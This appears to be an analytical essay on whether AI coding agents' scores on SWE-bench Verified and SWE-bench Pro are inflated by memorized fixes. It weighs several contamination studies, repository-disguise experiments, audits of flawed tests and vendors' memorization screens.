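According to OpenAI, every model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the issue for certain tasks. OpenAI's post shows three selected examples but gives no rate for the whole benchmark, so we can't tell from it how many such tasks there are. Chen and colleagues surveyed the whole benchmark and graded recall of a file or function name separately from recall of the repair's logic and of actual lines in the patch.

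### Solving the same task five times

Another approach is to compare a model's repeated answers to the same task. A model that has memorized a fix should write the same thing every time, whereas one that works it out should vary. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on nine Verified tasks. Three were the tasks in OpenAI's examples, three had suspect tests, and three were controls with no sign of contamination. The model attempted each task five times in separate conversations. For the similarity measurements, it saw only the issue text, not the repository.

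Song defines diversity as one minus the average similarity between pairs of patches, and combines it with the patches' similarity to the gold patch:

contamination score = 0.5 × *g* + 0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.2 × (1 − *s*)

Here *g* is the average similarity to the gold patch, *s* is the standard deviation of that similarity, and *d* is the diversity. A score of 0.6 or more counts as contaminated.

On each of the two Django tasks, the model wrote the same patch five times, taking about five seconds each time and doing no analysis first. The patches scored 1.000 on one task and 0.956 on the other. On the astropy task from OpenAI's post, the model wrote five different patches and scored 0.509, so Song reclassified that task as genuine reasoning. Another astropy task, from the group with suspect tests, scored 0.641. Its five patches were almost identical but didn't look much like the developers'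 fix, and Song suggests that the model had memorized some other solution. The remaining five tasks scored between 0.368 and 0.529.

Song reports that the score perfectly separates contaminated tasks from genuine reasoning (p ≈ 0.012). But this comparison uses the new labels, which come from the same measurements as the score. Under the original labels the separation is not perfect, because the astropy task from OpenAI's post scores lower than two tasks outside the suspected group. The formula also weights repetition heavily. Five identical patches receive 0.5 whatever they contain, so they need a similarity of only 0.2 to the gold patch to count as contaminated.

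A more basic problem is that easy tasks also produce identical answers. Augustin's comment and Grosse's proposed rule leave little room for variety, and a model that simply followed them could write the same patch five times. To rule this out, the study would need tasks that the model solved by reasoning, but it has none. Song chose control tasks with solve rates below 50 per cent, and only the patches for the two Django tasks passed the tests. All 35 attempts at the other seven tasks failed. The results therefore don't show whether correct answers that a model reasons out would vary, and Song acknowledges that nine tasks and one model are too few to generalize from.

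### Was the fix there to be learned?

Comparing patches can also miss memorization, since a model may remember how a fix works but write it differently. Wu and colleagues designed BenchChecker to look for evidence that the fix was in the training data, without comparing the model's patches.

They start from the premise that companies train models on recent copies of public code. A fix from 2019 is still in a library's 2024 version unless someone has since rewritten it, so a model can train on the fix even if its training data includes neither the pull request nor SWE-bench.

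BenchChecker first tests whether the model trained on the repository. It finds code that recurs within the project, cuts it off just before a word that is rare elsewhere, and checks whether the model can supply the word. A model that had never seen the project would still succeed sometimes, in about 8 per cent of trials for Python. At that rate, it would get five or more words right out of 20 only about 2 per cent of the time, so a result like that suggests that the project was in the training data. (The actual calculation gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.)

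In its second stage, BenchChecker searches for the gold patch in the repository as it stood when the model's training data ended, without involving the model itself. If the code there is similar enough to the patch, or passes the task's tests when used in place of the patch, BenchChecker counts the task as contaminated.

Wu and colleagues checked the method on three open models whose training data they could inspect. On Verified, it flagged 97.9 per cent of the tasks whose fixes were in that data and no more than about 10 per cent of the others. These rates measure how well the method detects whether a fix was in the training data, but they don't measure whether the models remembered it.

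They then applied BenchChecker to 159 leaderboard entries, 123 of them for Verified. The repository test was positive for every closed model and every project, so each task's result depended only on whether its fix had survived in the code. For the Claude 4 models, 174 of the 500 tasks counted as clean.

The ten best entries for Verified had resolve rates 5.2 to 11.8 per cent lower, in relative terms, on the clean tasks than on the full benchmark. The top entry fell from 78.8 to 74.7 per cent, and the best GPT-5 entry from 71.8 to 64.4 per cent. On tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, the relative drops were 20 to 29 per cent.

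Part of the overall drop occurs because the clean tasks are harder, not because of memory. Tasks of one to four hours make up 8 per cent of Verified but 14 per cent of the clean tasks for both entries. Reweighting the clean tasks to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty raises the top entry's score on them from 74.7 to 77.6 per cent and the GPT-5 entry's from 64.4 to 67.7 per cent. That leaves drops of about one and four points, respectively.

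Wu and colleagues also conclude that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder, but their results don't show a steady trend. For nine of the ten entries, the drop is larger on tasks of under 15 minutes than on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour. The large drops on longer tasks are based on only 21 to 25 clean tasks per model. For example, one Claude 4 Sonnet entry solved 14 of the 42 longer tasks, including 6 of the 25 clean ones, and two more successes would have almost closed the gap.

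Models may also have seen the fixes for some "clean" tasks. Most of the fixes in Verified date from before 2023, so a clean task is usually one whose fix someone later removed or rewrote. The model may still have trained on an older release, a copy of the project or the pull request. BenchChecker doesn't cover discussions of a fix, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss fixes in earlier training copies. If models remember some of the clean tasks too, the comparison understates the effect of memory.

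### Knowing a fix and using it

These tests show at most that a model has seen a fix and can reproduce some of it. They do not show that an agent used this knowledge to pass the task. GPT-5 had 15 attempts to get the tested model to recall the fix, and it knew the answer and included the task's identifier in its questions. A working agent gets an issue and a repository and is not told to recall anything. It may find the fault by tracing it through the code, even if the right question would have led it to reproduce the patch from memory.

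A fix in the training data does not guarantee a pass either. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks whose fixes counted as seen but which all ten leading entries failed. In 16 of them, the problem was localization, or finding the code to change. One of those 16 needed a single-line change to Django's time-zone code, but the leading system edited a different function, in the code for PostgreSQL databases. They describe such failures as memorized patches in the wrong place, but a simpler explanation seems to be that the system did not recall the fix.

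Comparing the patches from agents' actual runs with the developers' fixes gets closer to the question of use, but the results are hard to interpret:

- *PatchBench* (2026) examined repairs of security bugs. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone from the vulnerable code, 8.3 per cent of its patches closely matched the developers'. When it worked as an agent with the whole repository, 22 per cent did. *PatchBench* treats the close matches as memorization, but an agent that can read the rest of a project can also pick up its conventions and write more as its developers do.
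- *DDBench* (2026) examined 204 passing patches for bugs in distributed systems. Of these, 44 shared no line with the developers' fix and 53 were strongly similar to it. After reading the trajectories behind those 53, and checking whether agents did better on older bugs or more popular projects, the researchers found no strong evidence of memorization. They add that overlap between patches can't rule it out.
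- *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' work on refactoring and test-writing tasks with the original code. For test writing, the similarity was between 0.08 and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, where 1 would be a copy. This makes word-for-word recitation unlikely on those tasks, but an agent could still have remembered the general approach.

Occasionally an agent's own reasoning shows that it is using memory. GPT-5.2 wrote its remark about Django's `edit_only` parameter while solving the task, without being asked what it remembered. OpenAI cites this as an example from 31 nearly impossible tasks that the model solved. A pass that depends on a detail missing from the issue connects memory to the score much more closely than a patch that GPT-5 prompted a model to produce over 15 turns.

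## How much of the score depends on memory?

A model may remember the fix for a task that it could have solved anyway, so counting remembered fixes doesn't measure how many points they add to the score. To measure that, we would have to test the same model with its memories removed, which nobody can do with a commercial model. Chen and colleagues approximated this with SchrodingerRepo, a system that disguises a repository so that the bug remains but the code around it no longer looks familiar. If an agent relies on what its model remembers about Django, its score should fall when Django is hard to recognize.

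In their survey of what models recall from Verified, the figure of more than 65 per cent covered leakage of any kind, but every model recovered content from the patch or its tests on more than 18 per cent of the tasks. The 18 per cent figure is more relevant here because a model can't pass a task just by naming a file.

Even the 18 per cent may include some good guesses, since the models saw more of the issue as the questioning went on. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the survey on tasks newer than the models, which would have shown how often a model can produce patch content it has never seen.

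### Four ways to disguise a repository

To disguise the issue text, a language model rewrites it in different words and a different order, leaving out details that don't affect the task. Another model checks for missing requirements, and an engineer reviews the result.

SchrodingerRepo disguises the project's own names by splitting each one into words and swapping each word for another. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, can become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` then becomes `Ledger` wherever else it occurs. It renames folders, files, classes, functions and variables, but not Python's built-in names or those of outside libraries. The renaming doesn't change the files on disk. A translator between the agent and the repository converts everything the agent reads, including the issue, into the new names and converts the agent's commands back.

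The other two changes affect the code itself. Reordering shuffles the functions and classes within a file, except where Python needs one definition before another. Rewriting replaces the code around the bug with code that behaves the same but looks substantially different. To keep the cost down, Chen and colleagues reordered only the files the gold patch changes and rewrote only the regions it changes.

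To make sure the bug was still there, they then ran the task's tests on every reordered or rewritten version, and kept a version only if all regression tests passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also inspected 100 samples of each kind of change to confirm that the agent still had the same task and equivalent information.

These checks are sensible but leave gaps. A rewrite might break something that only the bug's tests cover, and a correct fix would then fail. Renaming has no test run of its own, so we don't know how often the translator corrupts a correct patch. Chen and colleagues could have measured this by sending the developers' own fixes through the translator and running the tests, but the paper doesn't describe doing so.

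According to Chen and colleagues, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang also altered SWE-bench tasks in 2025, to make the evaluation of agents more realistic. Chen and colleagues object that the fixed sets of altered tasks in earlier work of this kind could also end up in training data, so they generate new disguises from a random seed. They tested each task under three disguises and averaged the results.

### The cost of unfamiliar names

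These tests used mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of 250 actions per task. The table shows the resolve rates, in per cent, of two OpenAI models and one DeepSeek model on all 500 Verified tasks.

| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 |
| Issue reworded | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Names changed | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 |
| Code reordered | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 |
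| Code rewritten | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 |
| All four changes | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 |

Chen and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. The full disguise cut its score from 56.7 to 42.3 per cent, the largest drop among the four models. None of the four is among the strongest models of 2026, and those may not show similar drops.

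Renaming accounts for most of the drop in each model's score: all of DeepSeek's, 7.4 of GPT-5.1's 8.4 points and 6.4 of GPT-5.4-mini's 11.2. Rewording the issue doesn't change either OpenAI model's score and lowers DeepSeek's by two points, so the models don't seem to depend on the exact wording of a familiar issue. But a reworded issue can still contain the names of the project's classes and functions, and those may be enough to trigger recall.

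The more informative result is that rewriting the function around the bug lowered the models' scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. If agents often passed by reproducing a memorized patch line for line, the drop should have been larger, because the remembered lines would no longer fit. They may still remember what the fix does and adapt it to the new code, but word-for-word reproduction doesn't seem to account for much of the score.

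The disguise also roughly doubled the number of actions the agents took per task, from 11 to 20 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 46 to 100 for DeepSeek. More than 80 per cent of the extra actions were spent exploring the repository by listing folders, searching, reading files or running small pieces of code to see what they did. DeepSeek relied most on running code, and GPT-5.4-mini on reading and searching. The paper doesn't give the share of exploration in ordinary runs, so we can't tell whether the agents devoted a larger share of their actions to exploring or just did more of everything.

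Chen and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek lost the least because it explores the most, which lets it recover what the disguise hid. Gemini doesn't fit this explanation well. It took 51 actions per task before the disguise, slightly more than DeepSeek, and 92 after, but still lost 14.4 points. However, its tasks were the most exposed, so its result is not directly comparable.

The task django-11999 shows where the extra effort goes. In it, a user complains that Django overwrites a `get_FOO_display()` method he defined himself. With the original code, the agent listed the repository, searched the folder for database models for names of the form `get_..._display`, and found the line that installs the method without checking whether one already exists. It took 37 actions. With the disguised code, it searched source, test and configuration files before it found the same line, where the method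 was now named `render_%s_label`, and then kept investigating to confirm that this was the right place. It took 217 actions and submitted the same patch.

With the disguise, the agent took different steps to the same result on this task, and it came close to its limit of 250 actions. An agent that reaches the limit may fail a task it would have solved with more actions, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Some of the lost points may therefore be due to the limit rather than to an inability to solve tasks without familiar names.

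### Did the disguise remove memory or meaning?

The name `QuerySet` helps even an engineer who has never seen Django guess what the class is for, while `LedgerSuite` suggests a different purpose. Renaming may therefore make code harder to understand as well as harder to recognize, and either effect would lower the score.

The django-11999 run seems to show this. Chen and colleagues describe the agent searching the disguised code for methods related to "display", although the code now used "label" instead. If the bug report still said "display", its wording no longer matched the code, and that would slow down anyone, whether or not they remembered the fix.

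To rule out the possibility that the disguise itself makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues ran a control on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench's March 2026 set, all created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model can't remember those fixes, so the model's score should stay the same if the disguise only removes memory. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 17.27 per cent of the tasks both with and without the disguise, and they conclude that the disguise does not make tasks intrinsically harder.

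The control is too small to support that conclusion. A rate of 17.27 per cent is 19 tasks out of 110. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24 per cent of the tasks it had been solving when they were disguised, and the same proportion of 19 would be only four or five tasks. Even if the model had lost five tasks and gained none, a standard paired test on a single run would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Averaging over several disguises would reduce the noise but wouldn't add any tasks.

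The newer tasks are also much harder for this model, so the 19 that it solves are probably the easiest. If a bug is simple and its location is obvious, the model may be able to fix it after any amount of renaming. Chen and colleagues ran the control only on GPT-5.4-mini, so we don't know how the other three models would have done.

The number of actions is better evidence, because every task contributes to it, not only the few that the model solves. The disguise raised GPT-5.4-mini's average by 76 per cent on Verified, but by only 8 per cent on the newer tasks, from 15.8 actions to 17.1. If unhelpful names were the main problem, the agent should have needed to search much more on both sets. The difference suggests that the agent had needed fewer actions on Verified because it already knew where things were in the code.

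But the extra drop could reflect familiarity with the repository rather than memory of the fix. Chen and colleagues found that it was larger in old and widely used projects, as we would expect if models know those projects well. To separate the two, they would need to disguise new issues from the old SWE-bench projects. The model would know Django's layout but could not know the fixes, so any drop on those tasks would have to come from lost familiarity or lost meaning.

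Some of the effect certainly does not come from remembered fixes. Chen and colleagues also tested renaming on SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about code, where there are no fixes to recall. On 144 questions about three projects outside SWE-bench, renaming lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.35 to 66.40 points. DeepSeek lost less than half a point but needed 41 per cent more actions.

The disguise can also fail to remove memory. A model that reads about a web framework overwriting a user's display method may recognize the bug even if the files are renamed, and then recall how the developers fixed it. So a six-point drop on Verified could overstate how much remembered fixes contribute to the score, because the disguise removes other things too, or understate it, because the model can still recall some fixes.

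Chen and colleagues probably have the data to answer this better. They recorded how much each model recalled about every Verified task and which tasks it solved before and after the disguise. If remembered fixes explain the drop, it should be concentrated in the tasks where the model recalled patch content and close to zero where it recalled nothing. The paper doesn't report this comparison. Gemini's large loss on the 300 most exposed tasks fits this prediction, but we don't have its result on the other 200 for comparison.

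### What different amounts of recall would imply

Simple arithmetic can put limits on the effect of memory without any disguise. Suppose that a model solves a share *m* of the tasks by recall alone and succeeds on the rest at a rate *r*. Its score *S* is then

S = m + (1 − m) × r

which can be rearranged to give

r = (S − m) / (1 − m)

DeepSeek solved 72.8 per cent of the original tasks. The survey found patch or test content for 18 per cent of the tasks, and at least some evidence of leakage for 65 per cent. If DeepSeek solved 18 per cent of the tasks by recall, it must have solved 67 per cent of the rest. If it solved 65 per cent by recall, it solved only 22 per cent of the rest.

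These figures assume that the model always passes when it remembers the fix, and that memory doesn't help at all on the remaining tasks. The first assumption isn't true, since GPT-5.2 put the right lines in the wrong place when OpenAI asked it for the fix to django-11451. Treating *r* as the score the model would have had without memory also assumes that the remembered tasks are about as hard as the others. They may well be easier, since short and obvious fixes are also the easiest to memorize or guess. In that case, the score without memory would be higher than *r*.

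The 65 per cent figure is much too high for *m*. It includes tasks on which the model recalled only a file or function name, and it leads to an impossible result for the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 also showed evidence of leakage on more than 65 per cent of the tasks, but it passed only 44.6 per cent of them. So it failed at least a fifth of the tasks in Verified despite having some memory of them.

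Eighteen per cent is more plausible, but it could be too low, because a model that remembers the logic of a repair might not need to remember the exact lines. If the right figure were 30 per cent, DeepSeek would have solved 61 per cent of the remaining tasks.

If *m* is 18 per cent, recall raises DeepSeek's score by only about six points, from 67 to 73, because the model could have solved about two-thirds of the remembered tasks anyway. Recall weakens the evidence for planning much more. The remembered tasks make up 18 of the 73 points, so about a quarter of DeepSeek's passes would be no evidence either way about whether it can plan. The same 18 per cent would account for about four in ten of the passes by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, which pass fewer tasks.

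We can also treat a model's score on the disguised tasks as *r* and solve for *m*. This gives 18 per cent for DeepSeek, 17 for GPT-5.4-mini, 13 for GPT-5.1, and 25 for Gemini on its 300 exposed tasks. The first three are surprisingly close to the survey's figure. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the disguise removes familiarity and meaning as well as recall, but two quite different methods at least give estimates in the same range for the share solved by recall.

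The effect is smaller in BenchChecker's results, about one point for the top Verified entry and four for the best GPT-5 entry, but these results probably understate it. Memory of particular fixes seems to add between a few points and about ten to the scores of models tested in these ways. It could add more for larger models, which tend to memorize more of their training data.

### Tasks that should be almost impossible

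Some tasks measure recall more directly, because their hidden tests require something that the issue doesn't mention. An agent that works only from the issue and the repository should nearly always fail these tasks.

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models this way, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2 per cent of Verified, so if the model needed memory for all of them, memory added 6.2 points to its score from these tasks alone. Unlike the calculation for DeepSeek, this one counts only passes that the model could not have earned without memory. It leaves out ordinary tasks whose fixes the model remembered but could have worked out.

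OpenAI describes only one of the 31 tasks, django-14725, whose tests require the `edit_only` parameter. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's remark about the parameter to knowledge of Django's release notes, although the remark doesn't name a source. If OpenAI is right, removing the pull request and SWE-bench from the training data would not have stopped GPT-5.2 from passing this task.

OpenAI concludes that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they have seen in training, because they know details that the issue leaves out. The 31 tasks are reasonable evidence for this, but it is hard to judge how strong, because OpenAI doesn't report how many almost impossible tasks GPT-5.2 failed or how many attempts it had at each. Solving 31 of 35 such tasks would be much more surprising than solving 31 of 80.

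A model could also guess some of the missing details. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. OpenAI acknowledges that a model might think of creating such a function. The name is a natural one for a function that gets an annotation, and a strong model will guess names like this more often than a weak one because it has learned more about how Python programmers write code. If a model passed by guessing the name, the pass would reflect that general knowledge rather than memory of the fix.

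The same reasoning gives a ceiling for the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks. If nobody can pass those tasks without inside knowledge, an agent that solved every other task would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. Any higher score would have to come partly from memory.

When OpenAI published its analysis in February 2026, the best score on Verified was 80.9 per cent, still below the ceiling. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9 per cent, or about 470 tasks, for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, which describes its test results. Even if Mythos Preview passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones.

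This doesn't prove memorization, because the ceiling may be too low. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", but the calculation treats all of them as impossible. OpenAI chose them from tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so o3 may have solved some of them sometimes. Some tests cover behavior that the issue doesn't mention, but a careful engineer might notice that this behavior was also wrong and fix it anyway. Mythos Preview is a much stronger model than o3 and may be better at guessing what the developers wanted.

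A different estimate of the number of flawed tasks removes the puzzle altogether. Epoch AI put the benchmark's error rate at between 5 and 10 per cent, which would be 25 to 50 tasks. If those were the impossible ones, the ceiling would be between 90 and 95 per cent, and Mythos Preview's score would fall within that range. (Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" all the same.)

The ceiling could also be lower than 84 per cent. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. If some of the other 362 tasks have unfair tests, and o3 passed them consistently because it remembered the fix, the audit would have missed them.

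A model that scores below the ceiling may still have relied on memory. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6, but each could have passed some flawed tasks from memory and failed some sound ones. Results for the individual flawed tasks would be much better evidence than the total. If a model passes far more of them than we would expect from its results on equally difficult sound tasks, memory is the most likely explanation.

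### Removing the tasks that look memorized

Anthropic screens its results for memorization. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, the company removes traces of the benchmarks from the training data but still sees signs of memorization on SWE-bench Verified, Pro (a harder successor to Verified) and Multilingual (which covers nine programming languages).

For each attempt, a Claude model compares the agent's patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the agent's model had memorized it. Signs of memorization include identical code where other solutions were available and comments with the same distinctive wording. The Claude model ignores similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule-based check flags patches that copy a large part of the original comments.

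That instruction to ignore natural similarities is important because solutions can share many lines with the developers' version without being memorized, and a screen that counted every shared line as suspicious would flag far too much. *SWE Atlas* found that, by its measure, Claude Opus 4.6's passing solutions to refactoring tasks shared about half their added lines with the developers' version, and GPT-5.4's shared about a third. The paper takes these figures as evidence against word-for-word memorization.

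Anthropic flags a task if any attempt by any of the models it compares looks memorized, then recalculates the scores without the flagged tasks. At its reference threshold, a memorization probability of 0.7, this removes 8 to 15 per cent of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrows by at most 3.5 percentage points, from 13.1 to no less than 9.6 on Verified and from 24.4 to no less than 20.9 on Pro.

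Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement from one model to the next, and adds that the new model did better on internal benchmarks that had never been in any training data. This conclusion about the improvement seems fair, but it doesn't show how much memory contributes to either model's score, because two models that had both memorized a fifth of the tasks could still score very differently on the rest.

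The pass rates give some indication of how much the score depends on memory. As Anthropic loosens the screen and puts the flagged tasks back, Mythos Preview's score stays roughly the same, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 fall. So the flagged tasks are harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges that we would see this pattern if Mythos Preview had memorized some of the harder tasks. But its score hardly changes when the flagged tasks are removed, so they can't be keeping it above 90 per cent.

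Like other comparisons of patches, this screen misses an agent that remembers the repair but writes it differently. It might also miss the `edit_only` case, where the agent needs to remember only one name. The auditor is a Claude model judging other Claude models, and Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect.

Outsiders can't easily check the results, because Anthropic's headline scores still include the flagged tasks. In a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement, the company says only that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" when those tasks are removed, as quoted in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* by ddxgz, who writes on a personal website. The footnote doesn't support the claim in *SWE Atlas* that Anthropic left the tasks out of the scores it reported for Opus 4.7. ddxgz complains that Anthropic published the full Pro score of 64.3 per cent without naming the flagged tasks.

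Anthropic has since moved away from SWE-bench Verified. Its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still has a section on Verified, but its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal instead.

The Mythos Preview card also describes a run in which the agent worked out a solution, built it and tested it, and only then seemed to recall the developers' patch. The code it submitted had exactly the same helper functions as theirs. A comparison of patches would mark this task as memorized, and the final code probably was. But the agent already had a tested solution and may well have passed without remembering the patch.

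## What did the moves to SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro repair?

Benchmark builders tried to replace SWE-bench with SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and with SWE-bench Pro in 2025. Both times they tried to remove unfair tasks, and for Pro they also tried to choose code that models had not seen.

Unfair tests lower a score and remembered fixes raise it, but a model may also pass an unfair test because it remembers a detail that the issue leaves out, as in Django's `edit_only` task. Fairer tests therefore remove some of the advantage of remembering, even when the model has seen every fix.

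### Fairer tasks, the same old fixes

OpenAI's screening made the tasks fairer. GPT-4o's score doubled on Verified. To check whether this was only because the reviewers had removed the hard tasks, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long an engineer would need for them and averaged the scores of several scaffolds within each group. The averages rose within the groups as well, most clearly in the two easiest, as we would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks from every group.

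The screening changed nothing about what models had seen, since Verified consists of old SWE-bench tasks with the same public fixes.

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks o3 often failed, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

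According to OpenAI, the tests in 35.5 per cent of these tasks required the fix to be written in one particular way. Tests in another 18.8 per cent checked for features that the issue text did not mention, and a further 5.1 per cent of tasks had other problems, bringing the total to 59.4 per cent.

The pylint-4551 task is an example of overly strict testing. The task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value to expect. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. If an agent solves the problem with a function of any other name, the import fails and the tests never run.

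The task sympy-18199 has the opposite fault. Its pull request fixed three bugs in one function, but the issue text describes only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

These flaws survived a screening by three reviewers per task. Epoch AI had been confident that few would, partly because maintainers had approved every fix in the benchmark. But maintainers check that a fix is good and the developers' tests check that it works, and neither check shows whether the tests would accept a different, equally good fix.

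OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, but Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all of Verified for overly strict tests in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They gave two language models each issue and its tests, and flagged a task as too strict only if both models predicted that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. On a set of tasks whose status was known, this method caught 89 per cent of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the fair ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified, or 23 per cent.

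The 30 best public submissions solved 31 per cent of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88 per cent of the others. To find out how many of the failures were correct fixes, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests' strict requirements and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61 per cent now passed. Loosening any test will let some bad patches through, and when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches for those tasks passed too. The gap between 61 and 29 per cent suggests that many agents had fixed the bug but failed the original tests.

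A pass on one of these tasks is also hard to interpret. In django-16667, a form crashes when someone enters a very large year, and the hidden test requires the repaired code to return exactly `0-0-0`, a value the issue doesn't give. An agent that returns it may have guessed, followed the project's conventions, or remembered the fix.

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it argued that a higher score no longer indicated a better software engineer and increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The second claim goes beyond the evidence, because OpenAI probed three recent models and did not compare them with older ones. Dropping the scores still seems right, because the best model was failing about 95 tasks and at least 82 tasks in the benchmark had serious flaws, which left little room for real improvement. OpenAI recommended that other developers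 report SWE-bench Pro instead.

### Restrictive licences and longer changes

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, split into a public set of 731, a held-out set of 858 and a commercial set of 276.

The public and held-out sets of SWE-bench Pro use only code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reason that AI companies will leave such code out of their training data to avoid the legal risk. For the commercial set, they obtained private code from 18 startups.

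The commercial set is much better protected than the other two, because a company can't easily train on code that it can't get. The licences protect the other two sets only if companies respect them and nobody has copied the code elsewhere. *AgentSeal*, an audit posted on a forum of the AI platform Hugging Face, found text from 234 of the 731 public fixes in repositories other than the original, which shows that a licence can't keep a fix in one place. Some of these copies may be teaching material, and others may belong to testing tools that people built after Pro came out. The auditors had no dates for the copies, and they stress that their count does not show that any model trained on one.

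The held-out set's tasks are secret, but they come from public repositories, so a model may still have trained on the fixes. If a developer trained a model on the published Pro tasks, the model should score lower on the held-out set than on the published one. But if the model had only trained on a large amount of public code, its scores on both sets could be equally inflated. Scale AI has kept the held-out set for its own analysis, so outsiders have no scores to compare.

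Deng and colleagues also wanted longer tasks. In Verified, 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines. For Pro, they excluded changes of up to 10 lines, and the average fix changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Remembering a single file name therefore helps an agent less, because it still has to find the other files.

However, the instructions give the agent some information it would otherwise have to search for. The tasks come from the repositories' recorded changes, many of which had no clear bug report, so people wrote a problem statement for each task. They added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests would call. In one task, the agent has to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, look up missing details in Google Books. The requirements list four files to change and a new function, `stage_from_google_books`, to add to one of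 them.

Deng and colleagues say that such requirements describe behaviour without giving away solutions. This is mostly fair, because the requirements contain no code, but an agent given a list of the files does not have to find them. It still has to make several changes work together, which is harder than the typical one-file repair in Verified.

Without the added requirements and function names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7 to 8.2. Deng and colleagues attribute the drops to tests that reject valid solutions when agents have more freedom. Some of the decline could also come from agents having to work out more themselves, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

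### Public code and private code

When Scale AI launched Pro in September 2025, GPT-5 had the best public score, 23.3 per cent. Top models were then scoring over 70 per cent on Verified. Scores on the commercial set were lower again:

| Model | Public set (%) | Commercial set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 25.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 23.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 |
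| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The public scores in the table come from runs with at most 50 turns and a cost limit of $2. Deng and colleagues also report public scores of up to 43.6 per cent without the cost limit, and they mention the commercial scores of under 20 per cent alongside these. That comparison makes the gap between public and commercial scores look far too wide. The commercial scores match those Scale AI published at launch, so they probably come from runs with the cost limit.

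Scale AI's launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), presents the drop as a sign that models are worse at solving new problems in unfamiliar code. All six results fit that reading. The 4.9-point drop for Claude Opus 4.1 could be chance, since there are only 276 commercial tasks, but the 10-point drop for GPT-5 is too large to be chance.

However, the startups' code may be harder to work on. It may be less well documented, involve more complicated tasks or use a different mix of programming languages. In the public set, all models scored below 10 per cent on some repositories, while some models scored above 50 per cent on others. With differences that large, a different choice of repositories could easily move the average by 5 or 10 points.

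The gap also doesn't separate two possible advantages on public code, remembering the fixes and knowing the projects, because the commercial set removes both. It does give a company reason to expect a lower score on its own code than on the public tasks. The gap seems to have lasted into 2026, when Morph, a software vendor, still described a sharp drop on the commercial set for every model in a comparison of Pro scores.

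OpenAI tested directly for recall by using the same automated questioning on Pro as on Verified. It found some contamination on Pro, but the cases were much rarer and less serious than on Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

That is encouraging, but a 100-line fix is much harder to recite than a five-line one. OpenAI gives no recall rates for either benchmark, so we can't tell how much rarer recall was, or whether the licences contributed.

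### From 23 to 80 per cent in eight months

SWE-bench Pro was difficult at first, but OpenAI reports that the best result on its public set rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

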